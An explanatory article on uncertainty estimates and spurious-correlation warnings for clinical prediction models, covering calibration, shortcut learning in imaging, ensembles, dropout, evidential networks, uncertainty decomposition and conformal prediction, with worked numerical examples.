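# Uncertainty estimates and warnings of spurious correlation in clinical AI

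## What are the two warnings, and what do their terms mean?

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient has a disease now or will have a medical event later. Doctors have used simple ones for decades, for instance to estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease. Newer models use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large numbers of past cases. Some analyze X-rays or scans, others analyze patient records, and language models answer medical questions in prose. Any of them can be wrong about a particular patient, and researchers have worked on two kinds of warning that could accompany the output. An uncertainty warning means that the estimate is unreliable for this patient. A spurious-correlation warning means that the pattern behind the estimate may have little to do with the disease.

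In an invented example, a woman's ultrasound shows a tumour on one ovary. Her doctor enters her age, four features of the ultrasound image and her blood level of CA125 (a protein that ovarian cancers often raise) into a model, which returns a 12% risk that the tumour is malignant. Because this is above the referral threshold of 10%, a common choice for this disease, her doctor refers her to a specialist cancer surgeon. An uncertainty warning on her result might read: "Other models of similar quality give this patient anything from 4% to 35%." A spurious-correlation warning might read: "The estimate is high partly because someone ordered a CA125 test, and the hospital that supplied the training data ordered that test mostly for women whose scans already looked bad." In the second case, other models could also return 12%, and the estimate could still reflect one hospital's habits more than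 the tumour.

### Probability, discrimination and calibration

The 12% describes a group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, explain that a model's risk estimate is the probability of the event among people with the same values of the predictors, which are the model's inputs. Adding a predictor changes the group and therefore the risk. Because every patient belongs to an unlimited number of such groups, no single figure is her own true risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

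People judge such estimates on discrimination and calibration, which are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk will have the event.

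A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose two models sort the same 400 patients into the same four groups of 100, and Model B's estimates are always double Model A's.

| Group of 100 patients | Model A | Model B | Patients who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Third | 20% | 40% | 20 |
| Highest risk | 40% | 80% | 40 |

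Both models rank the patients in the same order, so their AUC is the same. But a clinic that treats everyone at 20% or above would treat 200 patients under Model A and 300 under Model B.

Real models can have similar AUCs but differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on the records of 2 million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked NICE Framingham. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

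Even so, developers often don't assess calibration. Van Calster and colleagues cited several reviews that found researchers assessed it far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, still describes it as the measure that machine-learning studies most often omit.

### What "unsure" can mean

A probability already expresses some doubt, since 50% is less decisive than 2%, but the probability itself can also be uncertain. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, illustrate the difference with two patients from a public heart-disease dataset. They resampled the dataset at random 1,000 times, fitted a simple regression model to each version, and measured how much each patient's estimated risk varied. One patient had a risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the models.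 The other had a risk of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. Although the second patient's risk is further from 50%, the estimate is less stable, so Kompa and colleagues would want more information about that patient before anyone decides.

Researchers classify uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the inputs do not determine the outcome. For example, two men of the same age, with the same blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history, both get a ten-year risk of 20%, but only one has a heart attack. A million more records of the same variables would not help the model tell them apart. A new measurement, such as a scan of their coronary arteries, might, but then the model would have different inputs and the men would belong to different reference classes. Textbooks often call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible",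 but it is irreducible only with the given inputs.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited or unrepresentative training data and could shrink with more data. Kompa and colleagues give the example of a model that locates organs on MRI scans and is given one from a patient with situs inversus, a condition in which the organs are mirrored. The uncertainty arises because the training data included too few such patients, or none, not because the scan is inherently ambiguous.

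More data of the same kind does not remove all epistemic uncertainty. Barreñada and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty by its source into estimation uncertainty (which patients were in the training sample), model uncertainty (which type of model and settings the developer chose) and applicability uncertainty (how hospitals measure things, and which patients they treat). They built models of ovarian cancer risk in 594 ways, varying the statistical method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. They trained each version on 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models, and applied all of them to the same 100 real patients.

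When only the random sample varied, the central 95% of estimates for a patient spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the average span was still 39 points with 10,000 patients, and for one patient it was 99 points. At a threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about what to do with a given patient. Yet these models had an average AUC above 0.9, and their average calibration was about the same as when only the sample varied.

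There are reasons not to take the 39 points literally. The large training sets were synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients, and cancer was common among them (37%), which widens the spread. A careful developer might also reject some of the 594 recipes. But Barreñada and colleagues think they more likely understated the problem, partly because all their models used the same six predictors. Whatever the exact figure, a standard confidence interval from a single study reflects only estimation uncertainty, so an uncertainty warning based on one can be far too reassuring.

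### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference in patients, equipment or practices between a model's training data and the setting where it is used. Under covariate shift the inputs change, for example because a hospital's patients are older, while the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. Under label shift the disease becomes more or less common, while patients who have it look the same as before. Shift can quickly ruin calibration. As Van Calster and colleagues note, a model developed where a disease is common may systematically overestimate risk where it is less common.

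Authors classify shift differently. Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, treats "distributional" uncertainty as a category beside the aleatoric and epistemic kinds, whereas Barreñada and colleagues count differences between populations as epistemic. The choice of category matters much less than whether a model's uncertainty estimate rises when shift occurs. Calibration does not guarantee that rise. Kompa and colleagues reasonably wanted it, writing that a properly calibrated model should report high uncertainty for values outside the range of its training data. But a calibration study shows how a model's probabilities fit one population, and the fit can fail in the next hospital without any change in how confident the estimates look.

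### Spurious correlations, confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them associated although neither causes the other. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives sunlight as an example. Sunlight raises vitamin D levels and damages skin cells, so vitamin D levels predict skin damage. On this account, vitamin supplements would not affect the damaged cells.

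In statistics, an association of this sort is spurious because it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the field's papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, that failed on new data, that a human would not have used, or that could do harm. Bell and Wang also point out that a correlation can be spurious in the strict sense and still predict well. For example, the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts the tide fairly well.

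For clinical models the strict sense is too broad, since it would condemn many good predictors. The useful sense is an association that does not reflect the disease process of interest and may vanish or reverse elsewhere. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model actually uses to make its predictions. (Usage is messy here as well: some imaging researchers apply "confounding" to any image feature that a person would clearly rule out, common cause or not.)

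The word "uses" can blur three separate claims: that a correlation exists in the data, that the model encodes the cue (someone could recover it from the model's internal numbers), and that the model relies on the cue for its predictions. Evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another. The best-known case shows how much work it takes to distinguish them.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was correlated with hospital in these data, appearing in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct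 for more than 99.9% of the films from both. The images therefore contained enough information to identify the hospital, but this does not establish that a pneumonia model relied on it.

Other results come closer to showing that the model relied on differences between hospitals. The pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled films but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, as one would expect if much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. On films from a third source, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.815, also below the pooled figure. Zech and colleagues then changed how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals in the training data, keeping the overall rate fixed. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on new films from the same hospitals but not on those from Indiana. This is good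 evidence that the model relied on the correlation between hospital and pneumonia, because only that correlation had changed. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, since that set contained just 39 films with pneumonia.

Models also sometimes encode a characteristic without relying on it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to establish whether a model used the information about race or sex that it encoded. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026), measured encoding and use separately on 230,697 X-rays from one American hospital. They tested six existing image networks, four trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays. For each of 24 patient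 characteristics, they checked how well a simple linear classifier could recover it from the networks' internal numbers. Then they subtracted the characteristic's linear trace from those numbers, retrained a classifier for findings such as fluid around the lungs, and recorded how far its AUC fell.

The classifier recovered sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered performance by less than 0.001. It recovered heart failure less well, with an AUC of 0.774, but removing heart failure lowered performance by 0.018, the largest drop. The method is limited because it removes only linear traces, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what was left. Kim and colleagues repeated the test on five characteristics with a nonlinear method and got the same ranking, which supports the result, but the data came from one hospital. The heart-failure result does not prove that the model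 uses a shortcut. Heart failure enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid, so a model that detects these signs on an X-ray should also pick up information about heart failure. Deciding whether a cue is spurious requires medical knowledge, which measuring reliance does not provide.

### A predictor need not be a cause

Doctors often predict a disease from its effects. Pneumonia causes a cough, for example, and there is no good reason to attach a warning to a model for using the cough to predict pneumonia. Castro and colleagues call prediction from effect to cause anticausal. In their example, melanoma produces the lesion's appearance, and a model predicts the melanoma from a photograph. Such an association is not causal in the direction of the prediction, but the disease produces it, so there is reason to expect it in other hospitals too.

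Assuming that changing a predictor will change the outcome can lead to bad decisions. Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality?*, imagine a model in which taking medication predicts a higher risk of death. Even if the model predicts well, stopping the medication would be a serious mistake. Less obvious forms of this mistake are common. Of 47 prediction studies in leading medical journals, 14 interpreted their predictors causally, often by suggesting that patients change them. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, blame the phrase "risk factor", which covers both the signs that identify whom to treat and the causes that treatment should target.

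A warning about causality therefore matters if a clinician or patient might try to change the predictor itself, or if the association depends on how a particular hospital cares for its patients. For example, one pneumonia model rated people with asthma as low-risk because doctors had treated them so intensively. The warning would not be useful for a diagnosis based on a stable symptom.

### Where the demand came from

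The pressure for spurious-correlation warnings came largely from imaging models that failed in new hospitals. Zech and colleagues described their 2018 study as the first to assess whether neural networks for radiology generalized to outside data. During the pandemic, researchers then built many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that accuracy was high on X-rays from sources in the training data but poor on those from other sources, because the networks could pick up differences in X-ray machines or patient positioning.

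The best-known argument for uncertainty warnings came in January 2021, when Kompa and colleagues argued that medical AI must be able to say "I don't know" to be safe for clinical use. They compared existing medical models to a hurricane forecast that gives a single point of landfall with no cone of uncertainty. Four of the most widely cited medical models since 2016, which read skin lesions, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, had no mechanism for abstention, which means withholding a prediction when uncertainty is high. Kompa and colleagues wanted such a mechanism to send the case to a human for a second look, and they were content for the model's output to stay on the screen.

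Most developers who adapt large pretrained models to medical images have not answered that call. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 such studies. Of these, 173 included independent external validation, the check that exposed the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, and only 10 reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

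## How does a clinical model compute how uncertain it is?

To report uncertainty, developers can start with a number their model already produces. The other methods try to correct that number, measure how much it would vary from model to model, or check whether the patient resembles those in the training data.

### Softmax probabilities and temperature scaling

The last layer of a neural network classifier outputs a score, called a logit, for each possible diagnosis. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits are 4 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia, the probability of pneumonia is 98%. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the largest probability, here 2%. It needs no extra computation, but it is often too low.

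Networks become overconfident partly because of how developers train them. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalizes a network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower this penalty by enlarging its logits, since the penalty is 0.010 when the correct answer gets a probability of 0.99 and 0.001 when it gets 0.999. Training therefore keeps pushing probabilities toward 0 and 1 even after accuracy on new patients has stopped improving. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, describe this overfitting as the known cause of overconfidence. In their tests, they left large pretrained image networks unchanged and trained only a final layer, which limits overfitting. Networks pretrained on labelled everyday photographs were still generally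 worse calibrated than networks pretrained without labels.

A softmax probability can also be extreme for an image unlike anything in the training data. The probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between diagnoses, and a very unusual image can lie far from it.

Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence by dividing every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax. The probability of diagnosis k, whose logit is zₖ, becomes:

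pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled patients who were not in the training data. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities toward an even split, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. With T = 2, the 98% above becomes 88%. The most probable diagnosis stays the same, but a decision based on a lower threshold can change. For example, at T = 2 a patient's estimated cancer risk would rise from 5% to 19%, crossing a referral threshold of 10%.

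Fitting the correction requires labelled data that the developer could otherwise have used for training or testing. The main limitation is that every patient gets the same correction. As *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Imaging via Mamba State Space Models* points out, temperature scaling provides no signal about an individual case. In a yes-or-no task, it leaves the patients in the same order from most to least certain, so it cannot help anyone choose which cases to review. It also cannot fix a model whose estimates are all double what they should be, because it moves risks below 50% in one direction and risks above 50% in the other. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the logit, can shift all the estimates in the same direction.

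### Ensembles, Bayesian networks and dropout

A deep ensemble measures how much equally good networks disagree about a patient, which the output of a single network can't show. The developer trains the same architecture several times, often five, from different random starting weights. For each patient, the average of the networks' probabilities is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty score. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, notes that the method requires no special layers or loss functions.

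Agreement between the members is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learned from the same patients and can rely on the same shortcut to reach the same wrong answer. The spread of their predictions also leaves out the effects of the choices of hospital and statistical method, which mattered so much in the ovarian cancer study.

Bayesian neural networks produce a similar spread by giving each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The training data narrow these distributions, and the prediction is the average over all plausible settings of the weights. Developers approximate this average because computing it exactly is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to every weight, which works poorly for large networks. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a bell curve to the weights that the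 network passed through late in training.

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest approximation to add. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If the developer leaves it on when the model is in use, each run on the same image gives a slightly different answer, and 50 runs give a mean and a spread. Seoni, Jahmunah and colleagues (2023), in *Application of uncertainty quantification to artificial intelligence in healthcare*, reviewed 145 studies from 2013 to 2023 and found that Bayesian methods were the most common kind of uncertainty method.

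The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* estimates that an ensemble takes about five times the training and enough memory for five models, while dropout can take 100 times the computation for each prediction. Neither should make the predictions less accurate, and ensembles usually improve them. With dropout, the spread of its predictions also depends on how many units the developer switches off and in which layers, so a wider spread may reflect a setting more than a gap in the data.

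### Evidential networks and distance scores

Evidential networks output probabilities and a measure of their uncertainty in a single run. For each diagnosis, they output an amount of "evidence", which is zero or more. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The estimated probability of a diagnosis is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. The uncertainty is the number of diagnoses divided by that sum.

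With two diagnoses and no evidence for either, both parameters are 1, so each diagnosis gets 50% and the uncertainty is 2/2 = 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, both parameters are 50, so each diagnosis still gets 50%, but the uncertainty is only 2/100 = 0.02. An ordinary softmax output would be the same in both cases.

The method requires a special training objective, which can reduce accuracy, according to the biosignal review. Its name is also misleading, because the "evidence" is a number that the network learns to output, not a count of similar patients. This number is not guaranteed to be low for an unfamiliar case.

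Distance scores make that comparison directly. van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, built one for a model that classifies tumours of the thymus, a gland in the chest, as low-risk or high-risk. The disease is rare, and they had only 132 patients, 100 of them for training. The model used two measurements from a CT scan, one of the tumour's roundness and one of its brightness, so each patient is a point on a flat graph. To score a "high-risk" prediction, they take the distance D from the new patient to the nearest high-risk training patient and the distance *a* to the nearest low-risk one:

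uncertainty = D × (D / a)

The score is low when the patient is close to others with the predicted label and far from those without it. But van Daalen and colleagues show that an outlier can also get a low score. In an example with invented distances, a patient with D = 0.2 and *a* = 0.4 gets a score of 0.1. A second patient with D = 1 and *a* = 10 gets the same score, despite being five times as far from the nearest training patient. The second patient is far from everyone, but is so much farther from those without the predicted label that the ratio of the two distances keeps the score low.

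Neural networks for images use thousands of internal numbers in place of two measurements. A method called deep deterministic uncertainty fits a density to those numbers over the training images and flags new images that fall where the density is low. It runs the network only once per image. However, an image can be similar to the training images and still be ambiguous. If a patient closely resembles 50 training patients, half of whom had cancer, a density score will not flag the case.

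### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Ensembles and Bayesian methods also offer a way to estimate how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. The usual calculation relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, entropy is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at 0% or 100%. If an ensemble has M members, the output of member m is pₘ and the average output is p̄, then:

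- total uncertainty = H(p̄), the entropy of the average
- aleatoric part = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), the average of the members' entropies
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part equals the mutual information between the diagnosis and the choice of member. In other words, it is how much someone would learn about the predicted diagnosis, on average, by finding out which member produced it. Two patients can have the same total for opposite reasons:

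| Probability of disease from each of four members | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The average is 50% in both rows, so the total is 1 bit. In the first row, every member has an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. In the second, every member has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic and come from the members' disagreement. If the split works, the clinic can use it to decide what to do. Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, suggest retaking the image when aleatoric uncertainty is high and asking an expert when epistemic uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes the split as standard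 for choosing which cases to label next, withholding predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The split has been heavily criticized, partly on theoretical grounds. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarizes a 2023 proof by Wimmer and colleagues that the epistemic part is not largest under complete ignorance. For example, if an ensemble's estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as if the training data had ruled out nothing, the epistemic part is only 0.28 bits. It rises to 1 bit if half the members output 0% and the other half 100%.

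In a small ensemble, the formulas can also count disagreement between members as aleatoric uncertainty. If four of five members give a patient a 0% risk and the fifth gives 10%, all the doubt comes from the fifth member's disagreement, yet the formulas put 0.09 bits in the aleatoric part and 0.05 in the epistemic part. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, proved that with two possible diagnoses, no other set of five outputs with the same total could have a smaller aleatoric part. So when the members are confident, the two parts can't vary independently. In experiments on small everyday photographs and handwritten digits, larger networks were more confident, and the epistemic share fell to about 20% of the total for the largest. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share.

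The empirical criticism is that the two parts tend to rise and fall together. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), found no existing method that separated them properly on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the entropy split and one alternative also failed to separate them properly. On chest X-rays, Baur and colleagues found significant correlations between the two parts for almost every method. They also tested how well each part detected artificially distorted films. The epistemic part should do better at this, but it clearly did so for only three methods on one type of network and four on another.

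Ensembles were among the best methods on both, which is the best argument for the split. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on three sets of medical images. Most of this team also worked on the critical paper about small ensembles. For most combinations and tasks, the part of the uncertainty that theory favours performed better, and ensembles again separated the two parts most clearly. These results support using an ensemble's split as a rough guide, but not telling a clinician that a particular patient's uncertainty is 92% epistemic.

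### Brier score and calibration error

To compare these methods, an evaluator scores their probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts patients into bins by estimated probability, measures the gap between the average estimate and the observed frequency of disease in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of patients. Lower values are better for both measures.

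Suppose five patients get an estimate of 10%, and one of them has the disease. Another five get 70%, and three of them have it.

- Brier score: (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21
- ECE: the gaps are |0.1 − 0.2| and |0.7 − 0.6|, so the average is 0.10

The same model can have very different ECEs depending on the bins. If all ten patients share one wide bin, the average estimate is 40%, four of the ten have the disease, and the ECE is 0. If the estimates differ slightly and each patient lands in a separate narrow bin, the ECE is about 0.36, because a single patient's outcome is always 0 or 1.

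Evaluators usually divide predicted probabilities from 0 to 1 into 10 or 20 bins of equal width. When a disease is rare, most patients fall into the lowest bin, and errors among the few at high risk barely affect the average error. Christensen and colleagues avoided this in their segmentation study by setting the bin edges so that each bin held 5% of the data.

A low ECE does not mean a model is useful, either. A model that gave all ten patients 40% would have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the 0.21 above, because it does not separate the sick from the healthy. The two measures can also lead to different choices between methods. In *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, which used electrical signals from muscles, four methods had the same Brier score of 0.112, but their ECEs ranged from 0.024 for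 plain softmax to 0.341 for an evidential network.

### Which method does best on medical data?

Most of the methods perform about equally well on patients like those in the training data. Baur and colleagues compared 13 of them, using two types of network, on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings. They scored each method by the probability that it would give a wrong prediction a higher uncertainty than a correct one. For most methods this probability was between 70% and 75%, with ensembles near the top. Random scores would give 50%, so the methods are better than chance, but many wrong predictions still have low uncertainty.

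Almost every method looked very well calibrated on the same films, with an ECE below 0.04. This average probably makes them look better than they are, since most of the findings are absent from most films. The largest gap in any bin was around 0.2 for most methods on one type of network and above 0.25 for almost all of them on the other. The evidential network was clearly the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4 on both types.

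Evidential networks can be well calibrated. In *DUET-Net*, a study of brain tumours on MRI, one had an ECE of 0.029, but the researchers ran that comparison on their own network design and preferred a different method. Calibration seems to depend on the details of the task and the training, so a developer cannot assume that a good result from elsewhere will carry over.

The largest recent comparison found no consistent winner. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used over 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets, covering three eye diseases: age-related macular degeneration (AMD), glaucoma and diabetic retinopathy. Besides dropout and an ensemble, they tried test-time augmentation, in which the model runs on 20 altered copies of each photograph (cropped, rotated or recoloured, for example) and averages the results. These were the ECEs for a general-purpose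 image network:

| Disease | Single run | Dropout, 50 runs | Ensemble of five | 20 altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.183 |
| Glaucoma | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.164 | 0.059 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.063 |

Dropout and the ensemble made little difference. The altered copies helped with two diseases and hurt with the third. On a network pretrained on retinal photographs, they lowered the AUC for AMD from 0.883 to 0.810. A training objective designed to improve calibration worsened it for all three diseases. When Jebeli and colleagues ranked cases by how likely the prediction was to be wrong, the ensemble's spread did worse than the plain softmax score in all nine combinations of disease and model.

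The ensemble's five members, however, shared one frozen network and differed only in the final layer, so their predictions had little scope to vary. Dropout also acted only on that layer. The results are therefore poor evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks, which did well on chest X-rays. The poor calibration for AMD and glaucoma probably arose because Jebeli and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight in training, which tends to raise its estimated probability for everyone. None of the methods they compared addresses this. Platt scaling on local patients is a simple way to correct this kind of error, but they did not include it.

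Recalibration has usually helped where researchers have tried it. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review, found 11 studies that used temperature scaling, which cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a median of 56%. Deep ensembles had the lowest ECE in five head-to-head comparisons. However, only 19 of the review's 78 studies reported calibration, and those may not be typical. Huang and Razavian tested recalibration on pretrained networks for retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. Networks that were badly calibrated beforehand generally remained worse calibrated than the others afterwards, so the choice of network still mattered.

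Some comparisons of uncertainty methods are unfair because only one of the methods is corrected with temperature scaling. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) recommends reporting results for both evidential and ordinary networks before and after this correction.

Neural networks should also be compared with simpler models. In *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, 60% of a neural network's errors fell in the third of patients with the highest uncertainty, so the uncertainty estimate had some value as a warning. But each prediction took about 121 times the computation, the network's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.076 was worse than that of all four classical models, and two of those models were also more accurate.

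A single model, recalibrated on local patients, is the sensible starting point for a developer with a limited budget. An ensemble of separately trained networks is the best-supported upgrade, but its advantage on familiar data is often small, so the developer should measure it before paying for the ensemble.

### Uncertainty maps in segmentation

Segmentation models outline a structure, such as a tumour, by estimating the probability that each pixel belongs to it. Applying the same formulas to each pixel gives an uncertainty map. The map shows a radiologist which part of the outline is in doubt, whereas a single score can only flag the scan for another look. That matters in radiotherapy planning, for example, where the outline determines which tissue receives the dose.

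Segmentation also allows a more direct test of aleatoric uncertainty, because several experts can outline the same image. Christensen and colleagues used lung scans and MRI scans of throat tumours, each outlined by four radiologists, and retinal photographs outlined by five ophthalmologists. They checked whether the uncertainty maps were bright where the experts disagreed. An ensemble of five ordinary segmentation networks performed very well across the tasks, although some competing methods were designed to reproduce expert disagreement.

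In the lung scans, the radiologists disagreed mostly about whether a nodule was there, and less about where its edge was. A map of per-pixel uncertainty represents this poorly because it shows the same uniformly uncertain patch whether the nodule is present or absent as a whole or each pixel is separately in doubt. Models such as the probabilistic U-Net instead generate several complete outlines, some of which can be empty, for a radiologist to compare.

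Sorting scans by uncertainty requires reducing each map to one number. Averaging over the image makes large nodules look uncertain just because they are large, since larger structures have more uncertain pixels. Christensen and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the length of the outline. Another option is to work with the measurement the clinician needs. *Reliable Radiologic Skeletal Muscle Area Assessment* describes a model that measures muscle area on scans to help diagnose cachexia, the muscle wasting that often accompanies cancer. Its developers used the uncertainty from an ensemble to sort the area measurements by reliability. They also tried dropout, but it gave slightly less accurate outlines and took more computation per scan.

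## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and does it hold in a new hospital?

Softmax scores, ensembles and evidential networks don't guarantee how often the model will be right. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, adds such a guarantee to an existing model. It turns the model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true diagnosis. A long list means the model could not narrow down the diagnosis.

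Developers can use conformal prediction without retraining the model, and its guarantee holds for any type of model, accurate or not. But the guarantee holds only on average across many patients, and it depends on an assumption that often fails in a new hospital.

### The split conformal algorithm

The usual version, split conformal prediction, requires labelled patients whom the developer did not use for training. These are the calibration patients. With n of them and a target coverage of 1 − α, the steps are:

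1. For each calibration patient, compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α) and round up to a whole number, r. The threshold, q, is the r-th smallest score. If r is larger than n, every set must contain every diagnosis.
4. For a new patient, compute one minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and include every diagnosis for which the result is at most q.

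Suppose there are 19 calibration patients and the target is 90%. Then r = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, say 0.75. The model gives a new patient a 0.62 probability of pneumonia, 0.30 of heart failure and 0.08 of a blood clot in the lung. The scores are 0.38, 0.70 and 0.92, so her set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new patient is like the other 19, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1st to 20th when all 20 scores are put in order. Her set misses the true diagnosis only if that score comes 19th or 20th, and the probability of that is 2/20, or 10%. Ties can only raise the coverage. This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

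The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 20 patients were equally likely to appear in any order. Patients drawn at random from one population are exchangeable, but calibration patients from one hospital and a new patient from another usually are not.

The same procedure works for a numerical outcome, such as length of stay. The score is then the size of the model's error in days, and the prediction is an interval that extends q days on either side of the estimate.

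Prediction sets can reach their target coverage and still be useless. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a yes-or-no diagnosis with a 90% target. The sets could contain only the right answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and only the wrong answer for 10%. They could also contain both answers for 90% of patients and only the wrong answer for the rest. Coverage is 90% in both cases, but in the second the sets never narrow the diagnosis to the correct answer. Sets can also be empty. If q is 0.3 and the model gives each answer a 50% probability, both scores exceed q and neither answer is included. A hospital would need a policy for such cases.

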